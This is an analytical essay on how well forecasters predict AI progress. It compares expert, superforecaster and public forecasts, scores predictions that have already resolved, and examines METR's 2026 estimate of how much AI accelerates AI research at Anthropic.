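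The AGI dates also assume that AGI will arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100, and the median date if it does is 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The experts' dates imply a 60% chance by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057. These estimates are approximate, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

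### Groups that change places

On two questions, Murphy and colleagues compared the groups' forecasts for several dates. One was the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. The other was the share of sales of recently approved American drugs that will come from drugs discovered with recent AI methods. These are the values of δ for each group's median forecasts:

| Forecast | Experts compared with superforecasters | Experts compared with public |
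|---|---|---|
| Driverless trips, 2027 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Driverless trips, 2030 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | −0.23 | 0.28 |

Values that start near zero and move away from it would mean that the groups agreed about the near future and disagreed later. Experts and the public come closest to this pattern on driverless cars, but experts and superforecasters differed more about 2027 than about 2030.

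The public expected AI-discovered drugs to have a larger share of sales in 2027 than experts did (2.5% compared with 1.6%), but a smaller share in 2040 (15% compared with 25%). Superforecasters, who are usually more cautious, expected 45% for 2040. Whether a group is optimistic or pessimistic about AI therefore depends on the milestone and the date.

### Disagreement within a group

A group's median doesn't show how much its members disagree. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. This interquartile range measures disagreement between experts. The experts also gave ranges to show how unsure they were about their own forecasts, and these were almost the same, typically running from 9% to 28%.

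Murphy and colleagues combined the two by fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions. They then divided the variance of the result:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between forecasters

Across all the questions that allow this calculation, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty for 49%.

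For work hours, the standard deviation of the combined distribution rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. Disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The standard deviation from disagreement alone was therefore about 3.4 points for 2025 and 15 for 2030, which looks like a clear case of forecasts diverging over time.

But everyone expected use of AI to grow, and larger numbers leave more room for differences in percentage points. On driverless cars and drugs, the picture changes if the spread is measured as a ratio:

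| Forecast | Middle half of the combined distribution | Upper end divided by lower end | Variance due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trips, 2027 | 2.7% to 20.1% | 7.4 | 47% |
| Driverless trips, 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 6.7 | 47% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.1% to 6.8% | 6.2 | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 6.5 | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 6.4 | 52% |

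Between 2027 and 2040, the experts' range for drugs becomes eight times as wide in percentage points but hardly changes as a ratio. Disagreement also accounts for no larger a share of the variance in 2040 than in 2027. A drug company planning its investments may care more about the gap in percentage points. The ratio is encouraging for anyone trying to find out whose forecast is better, because the forecasts for 2027 already differ enough that the difference should be visible that year.

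Experts' probabilities for a major mathematical result follow the same pattern. FRI asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 50% for 2030, a gap of 40 points, and from 30% to 81% for 2040, a gap of 51 points. Converted to odds, the upper answer is nine times the lower one for 2030 and about ten times for 2040.

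FRI's June summary does not give this kind of range for time horizons or AGI. It reports that experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, but those dates seem to describe the typical expert's own uncertainty. Across LEAP's other questions, experts on average disagree with one another roughly as much as each is unsure. If that were also true for AGI, the middle half of their median dates would span about 26 years too. The medians for experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, so knowing someone's group would then help very little in predicting when they expect AGI.

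### Do early and late forecasters differ about the near term?

FRI could compare the near-term forecasts of panelists who expect AGI early with those of panelists who expect it late, but its June summary does not include this comparison. Group medians and ranges cannot replace it because they do not show how each panelist's forecasts are paired. Suppose four panelists forecast time horizons of 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours for the end of 2026, and AGI in 2035, 2045, 2055 and 2065. The median and range for each question would be the same whether the panelist who forecast 5 hours expected AGI in 2035 or in 2065. The result at the end of 2026 would be some evidence about whose AGI date to trust if longer horizons went with earlier AGI dates, but not if the two were unrelated.

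Murphy and colleagues plan to study whether panelists whose short-term forecasts are accurate have different long-term views. That would be useful even if experts as a group have been too cautious, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* when he scored AI forecasts against 18 months of progress.

The written explanations suggest that some panelists disagree about what has happened so far. One expert thought that nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the progress of the past three years immense and thought five more could bring highly autonomous systems. Experts who expected fast progress often cited steady growth in capabilities, and many mentioned that AI might improve itself. Those who expected slow progress pointed to shortages of energy and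 training data, or thought AI would need a fundamentally new design.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts and superforecasters ended up closer together, and the public ended up further below both. Although all three averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than a level, while 15% raised theirs by more than a level.

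### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

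On average, experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The middle half of the experts' answers for the rapid scenario ranged from 10% to 30%. The public gave the rapid scenario a 26% chance, slightly more than the experts did, although it expected less progress on most other questions.

FRI at first presented these averages as the chance of each scenario, but it had asked participants to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress. A critic pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. For example, a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote can have a 90% chance of winning.

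An expert's answer could depend heavily on whether they report the average share they expect or the share they think most likely. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. If both report the average, both answer 23%. If they report the most likely share, the second expert answers 0%. Readers therefore can't tell from the published average of 23% how many experts considered rapid progress a serious possibility.

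The critic also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, including household robots that can unload a dishwasher, and that participants had no slower option. Someone who expected AI to stall would have had to choose the same scenario as someone who expected steady improvement.

One of the report's authors replied that participants only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered slower progress and the rapid one covered faster progress. Some participants had even said that the slow scenario had already happened. The author preferred to offer few scenarios because a longer list would make the survey more tiring, and defended the question about other panelists because FRI can eventually score the answers and reward accuracy. This explains why FRI asked the question that way, but the answers still aren't probabilities.

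The Forecasting Research Institute later changed the report's wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post launching the panel, that post was corrected in the same way, and titotal explained the error in full.

A separate survey, led by FRI's Ezra Karger, also found more disagreement within groups than between them. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the survey gave three scenarios for 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups' average answers were fairly similar, although superforecasters leaned towards slower progress. Most participants didn't expect even rapid progress to raise economic growth above 4% a year. Disagreement was especially wide among those who expected rapid progress,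 with some thinking AI would come to dominate the economy and others expecting little economic effect.

### When milestones move separately

One-off surveys of AI researchers go back further than LEAP. Sarma and colleagues cite a median date for human-level AI of 2061 from a survey published in 2018. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 2047. Sarma and colleagues ask whether researchers were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median fits that habit, since it was 24 years away. So does the median of 2050 that LEAP experts gave in 2026, also 24 years away, although FRI's definition of AGI differs from the one in the older surveys. The 2061 median doesn't fit, because researchers gave their answers in 2016, when it was 45 years away.

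The 2023 survey's median dates for automating every task and every occupation were far apart, so it matters which one people quote. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have quoted the task date far more often. It combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate and shows the middle half of individual forecasts, to make it harder to pick a convenient number.

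Forecasts for different milestones don't always move together. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, while the date for the first general AI system has moved little. If the weaker system is a step towards the stronger one, forecasters now seem to expect less time between them. As a hypothetical example, if the first date moved from 2027 to 2029 and the second stayed at 2033, the gap would shrink from six years to four.

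Forecasters might have good reason to expect a shorter gap between the two milestones, for example if they now think AI will speed up its own development more than they previously expected. But the change could also come from the wording of the first question. If a milestone requires a particular test and nobody runs it, the forecast date will move later even if AI improves as expected. That delay would be no reason to change the forecast for the second milestone.

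The people forecasting may also have changed, which can move a group's forecast even if no one changes their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* follows named individuals for this reason. On a public site, people can also answer one question and skip the other, so the two dates may come from different people. LEAP can avoid both problems by asking the same panelists again about eight-hour tasks and AGI, and checking whether those who change one date also change the other.

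## Forecasts that have come due

It will be years before LEAP can show whether panelists who forecast the short term well hold different views about the long term. Other forecasts of AI progress have already come due, though, and several groups have scored them. The scores show fairly clearly whose near-term forecasts were closer, but they are much weaker evidence about whose forecasts for the 2030s and beyond to trust.

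### Which way the forecasts missed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
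|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which is valid only if the questions were independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so together they probably provide little more evidence than a single question would.

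Forecasters had already made the same mistake on MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that an earlier set of forecasts for these benchmarks had been scored about a year before, and the actual results were far into the upper tail of the forecasts.

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole tournament. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, and experts expected more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So the experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress quickly.

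Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits both rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

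People who follow AI closely did better on 2025. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, whom it found mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
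| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Some benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low, but none missed by more than about 20 points. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, partly by luck. OpenAI announced a much higher score for its o3 model while people were still submitting forecasts. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made after was about 10% too high.

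Todd covers a longer period, the 18 months to October 2026, and compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

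Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to his article, AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025, which matches Epoch's figure, and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most panelists on both benchmarks.

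At least on benchmarks, the AI Digest respondents are an exception to the claim in Todd's title that "almost everyone" underestimated AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than his later forecast for the end of 2026. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Todd's article also makes the misses look more one-sided than they may turn out to be, because he wrote it in October about forecasts for the end of December. A forecast is shown to be too low as soon as AI passes the forecast score, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Todd thinks one of his own forecasts might be too high. He expected leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

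He is also assessing his own predictions. He counts about three from a March 2025 article as on track and three or four as too slow. He concedes that these weren't formal forecasts, so he had to decide what counted as correct. His five LEAP forecasts leave less room for judgement because he gave a range for each. Two results fell outside their ranges, both because AI progressed faster than he expected. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate his errors, but they support the article's argument.

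### Revenue and mathematics

Epoch considered the revenue miss the most striking result of the 2025 survey. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given nearly $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure explains about half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue, as only 58% of their 80% intervals included the true figure, compared with 87% for RE-Bench.

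Revenue forecasts were too low again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of the year, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low. Todd gives the scenario's figure for the largest company in September 2026 as $38 billion, and its authors mention $55 billion for 2026, but Anthropic's revenue that September was around $65 billion.

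Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He treats the problem as apparently solved but says that formal validation could take years. He is less cautious about the hundreds of other open problems that he says AI had solved by October, though the article he cites from *The Economist* describes this as OpenAI's claim.

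If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, it could also count as evidence on a question in the 2023 study that brought together sceptics and researchers concerned about AI. The sceptics thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group did, so it would favour them by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, but it would not test their view of what AI capable of it leads to.

### *AI 2027* against its own schedule

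*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, made dated predictions about revenue, computing power, benchmark scores and much else. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compared these predictions with events and concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did so in October. Growth that took two months in the scenario took about six in reality, a pace of roughly a third. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

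Dividing the scenario's remaining schedule by the average pace produces new dates:

new date = April 2025 + (months after April 2025 in the scenario ÷ pace)

The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Its authors also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

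The average depends on how they combine the individual results. They graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gives 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the first method because they think computing power is a weaker measure of AI capability than the others. That is reasonable, but the choice affects the forecast. With the formula above, 58% puts the start of the takeoff in spring 2028, and 84% puts it in spring 2027.

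Some results depend as much on changes to the authors' estimates as on events. Uplift in AI research scored lowest, at a pace of only 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that nobody can observe uplift directly, and that the team had since lowered its estimate for the start of the scenario. The team compared a new estimate for early 2026 with the old, higher one for April 2025, so most of the growth in between disappeared. In another reply, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

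The same problem is clearer in time horizons. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Progress was therefore either about on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which trajectory the forecasters treated as their prediction.

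By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from faster progress, because they also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The removed benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, where the score had risen from 72% to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%. Dropping expired predictions makes sense in a measure of current pace, but it also removed one of the scenario's worst results.

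Their biggest error in August was about public attention to AI, which a survey showed had hardly grown. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. A reader answered that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and one of the forecasters agreed that outsiders should trust the measure over the team's impressions. The same forecaster thought they could have left public attention out when calculating the pace, because it doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the pace and shortened the forecast.

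The written parts of the scenario are harder to grade. Its authors judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace, though the leading company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the three to nine they had predicted. In August they called the section on automated coding in early 2026 very accurate, but considered the mid-2026 section more of a miss because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

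Self-grading is a problem here even if the authors are entirely honest. They published their data and much of the criticism above, but they also choose the categories, estimate the quantities that nobody can measure, and know how each decision will affect a result that feeds into their own forecasts. An outside grader with a list of measures fixed in 2025 would have had fewer decisions to make.

The grade also covers only the trend extrapolations for 2025 and 2026, the least controversial part of the scenario. A forecaster who expects AI progress to stall in 2030 for lack of computing power could accept that progress so far has run at 80% of the scenario's pace without changing that forecast. The authors doubted that anyone could be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would start in 2027.

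### When everyone misses together

When a result surprises two forecasters equally, both have good reason to change their forecasts, but the result favours neither of them.

Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote in April 2026 that AI agents had improved at programming faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Since January, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their median forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) milestone earlier by a year and a half or slightly more, so their medians were still about two years apart.

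A reader of the August update pointed out that the two forecasts were not converging and that the ratio between them was growing. Lifland's expected wait for AC was about 1.6 times as long as Kokotajlo's in January and 2.7 times as long in August. Lifland replied that a ratio exaggerates the practical difference when both waits are short, but he was still somewhat concerned. Another author wrote of increasing angst about the gap. The two forecasts came together only in November, after METR published a different kind of evidence.

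Researchers elsewhere also came to expect faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a change from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be noticeably faster. Todd says his own forecasts were low because, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the old one. Giving up the old trend corrects his forecasts for 2026 but doesn't show how long the fast trend will continue.

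When two forecasts both miss by a wide margin, the result may favour the closer one less than their stated uncertainties imply. Suppose one person forecast 30% on a benchmark and another 35%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the result was 60%. Under a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of the second person. But a result this far from both forecasts suggests that the standard deviations were too small. If they had been 20 points, the ratio would have been only 1.4 to 1.

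Forecasters must also decide what to change after a miss, and they usually have more than one option. METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, persuaded the AI Futures Project that uplift had been lower than it thought when it wrote the scenario. The project lowered its estimate of the starting level but did not conclude that uplift was growing more slowly.

The choice can matter more than the miss. In an invented example, a forecaster expects uplift minus one to start at 0.25 and double every five months. It would reach 1 after ten months and 19, Kokotajlo's requirement for AC, 21 months later. But after ten months, the forecaster measures only 0.5.

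| Explanation of the miss | Doubling time from now on | Remaining time to AC |
|---|---|---|
| No miss (the original forecast) | 5 months | 21 months |
| The starting level was half as high | 5 months | 26 months |
| Growth was half as fast | 10 months | 52 months |

Both adjustments fit the new measurement exactly, but one delays AC by five months and the other by more than two and a half years. A sufficiently precise measurement a few months later could distinguish between them, but measurements of uplift are not that precise.

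A forecaster with long timelines can similarly keep them when progress is faster than expected. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is how much they think benchmarks show about progress towards AI that can replace people. When scores rise faster than expected, someone with Erdil's view can give high scores less weight and keep the same date. This may be right, since high scores have often turned out to mean less than people hoped. But a forecaster who always makes this adjustment will never learn anything from benchmarks.

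### From short range to long range

The 2022 tournament is one of the few direct tests of whether accurate short-term forecasters tend to hold particular long-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to hold particular long-term views, their records would have been a reason to trust those views.

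This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the accuracy scores combined AI with hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and other subjects, which could hide a link between accuracy about AI and views on AI risk. On the four AI questions above, experts as a group did better than superforecasters, and they also gave a much higher estimate of extinction from AI. But they gave higher estimates for every other danger too, so their higher estimate for AI may be unrelated to their better record on benchmarks.

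The AI Digest survey covers dates rather than risk, so it shows more directly whether people who disagree about the 2030s also disagree about the next year. To some extent they did, as respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 than those who expected it later.

However, the higher forecasts were not more accurate. The early group's average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014 and the late group's was +0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found no significant difference (p = 0.39). The median forecasts were already close to the results, so respondents gained little accuracy overall by expecting more progress than the median. Because 90% of respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040, the survey included few people with very long timelines and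 can't show how well someone like Erdil would have done.

Evidence about forecasts over decades is rare, partly because, as Open Philanthropy points out, long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. An exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about 40 possible changes to national borders. By 2022, his team could score all the answers.

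They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Subject | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists forecast significantly better than the generalists, and not only because they predicted more often that countries would acquire nuclear weapons. When specialists put the chance of a country doing so above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Accuracy declined on both subjects as the forecast period lengthened, but about two and a half times as fast on borders.

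Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy lasts longer where forecasters have an advantage at the start, which would make near-term records more useful. But this suggestion rests mostly on a comparison between two subjects, and the samples were small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of them counted as nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly and have well-known causes, to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

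The 1997 group also forecast the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their average answers reverse the idea of agreeing now and splitting later:

| Nuclear weapon used within | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in those first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record. That record doesn't help us choose a forecast for 2047 or 2097, because the two groups agree about those dates. It also depends on a single event not happening. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73.

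AI progress has little in common with the border and proliferation questions. Only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions involved a change within 25 years, while the best FrontierMath score went from 2% to about 40% in one year. Specialists could also study countries that had already built a bomb or given one up. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, which makes it more like nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable. The most important long-range AI forecasts are about whether there will be a sudden break, and the researchers worry that people who forecast well in quiet periods may be especially likely to get one wrong.

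Even a correct forecast may come from a bad explanation. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who each give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime will probably collapse but would almost certainly build a bomb if it survived. The other thinks it will probably survive but is unlikely to build one. The regime did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006. They get the same score, although one was right about the weapons and the other about the regime, and they should now disagree about what North Korea will do next. Forecasters who agree about AI in 2027 may also have different reasons, which scoring their forecasts would not reveal.

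Tetlock and colleagues also describe how both sides of the debate over long-range forecasting can explain away almost any result. Believers can blame a failure on a poor study or an immature science, and sceptics can attribute a success to luck or an easy question. The researchers propose that opponents design studies together and commit in advance to how far each result would change their minds. In their example, sceptics put the chance of finding a large advantage for specialists at 10%, and believers put it at 50%. Finding one would then favour the believers by 5 to 1, and failing to find one would favour the sceptics by 1.8 to 1.

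The tournament includes a forecast of this kind about AI, which resolves in 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the experts if he does, but only about 1.1 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters if he doesn't.

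## Measuring the speed-up inside a laboratory

Forecasters who disagree about the 2030s often expect the same benchmark scores next year. Directly measuring how much AI speeds up AI research could distinguish their models sooner. METR attempted this measurement at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and published the results on 5 November.

METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and then how much of that speed-up was due to AI. The first estimate is another trend fitted to test scores, with the usual weaknesses. Only the second concerns AI's effect on its own development, and it is much harder to make.

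### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, figures on computing power and headcount, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR staff also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

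*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) notes that AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

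This result depends heavily on recent unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, according to documentation for a Haiku model cited by Zvi. Adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence, some of which it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

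METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Suppose computing power and better methods had each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

### How much of it came from AI

METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. It used interviews, surveys and internal records to rule out training compute as an explanation and weigh the remaining ones. It could not run an experiment, because there is no second Anthropic working without AI to compare with the first.

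Interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher cited by Brinsa said staff had been skipping some experiments because setting up a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI's help they now tested far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR concluded that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

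At this stage, AI mostly assisted people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. It also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant ones. But it had little confidence in that finding because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got new information.

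Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two estimates and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With the same share, METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 would give about 1.2 and 2.4.

### Productivity and the pace of progress

Anthropic employees reported a much larger gain in their own productivity. In October, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

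The equations of the AI Futures Model show that even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. The table assumes that AI adds only coding labour, that coding labour and computing power matter equally for experiments, and that research accounts for half of overall progress and growing computing power for the other half.

| Coding labour multiplied by | Research speeds up by | Overall progress speeds up by |
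|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 44 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, making programmers 1.7 times as productive speeds up overall progress by 7%, and making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes 44 times as much coding labour. These numbers are only illustrative, but Lifland and colleagues make the same point without them. METR's estimate may be too high. If it is right, and the employees' estimate is not far too low, then either AI is contributing something besides code, such as better choices about which experiments to run, or the model underestimates the value of extra coding.

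METR has long distrusted self-reports of this kind. METR (2026) warned in a May 2026 note on its own survey of AI use that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also objected, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report published the same month as the note, that the company's staff survey was too small, poorly framed and made up of coarse questions, and that it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

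Controlled experiments have become harder to run, so they can't easily replace the surveys. METR's February 2026 update on uplift describes problems with its developer study. AI enthusiasts were reluctant to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. And it could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several AI agents working at once.

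Counting code avoids the problem of relying on people's answers, but it raises another. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if coding counts for a third of research output and the inputs multiply together, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2.

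That calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI wrote most of the code. If AI writes longer code for the same purpose, the true increase is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

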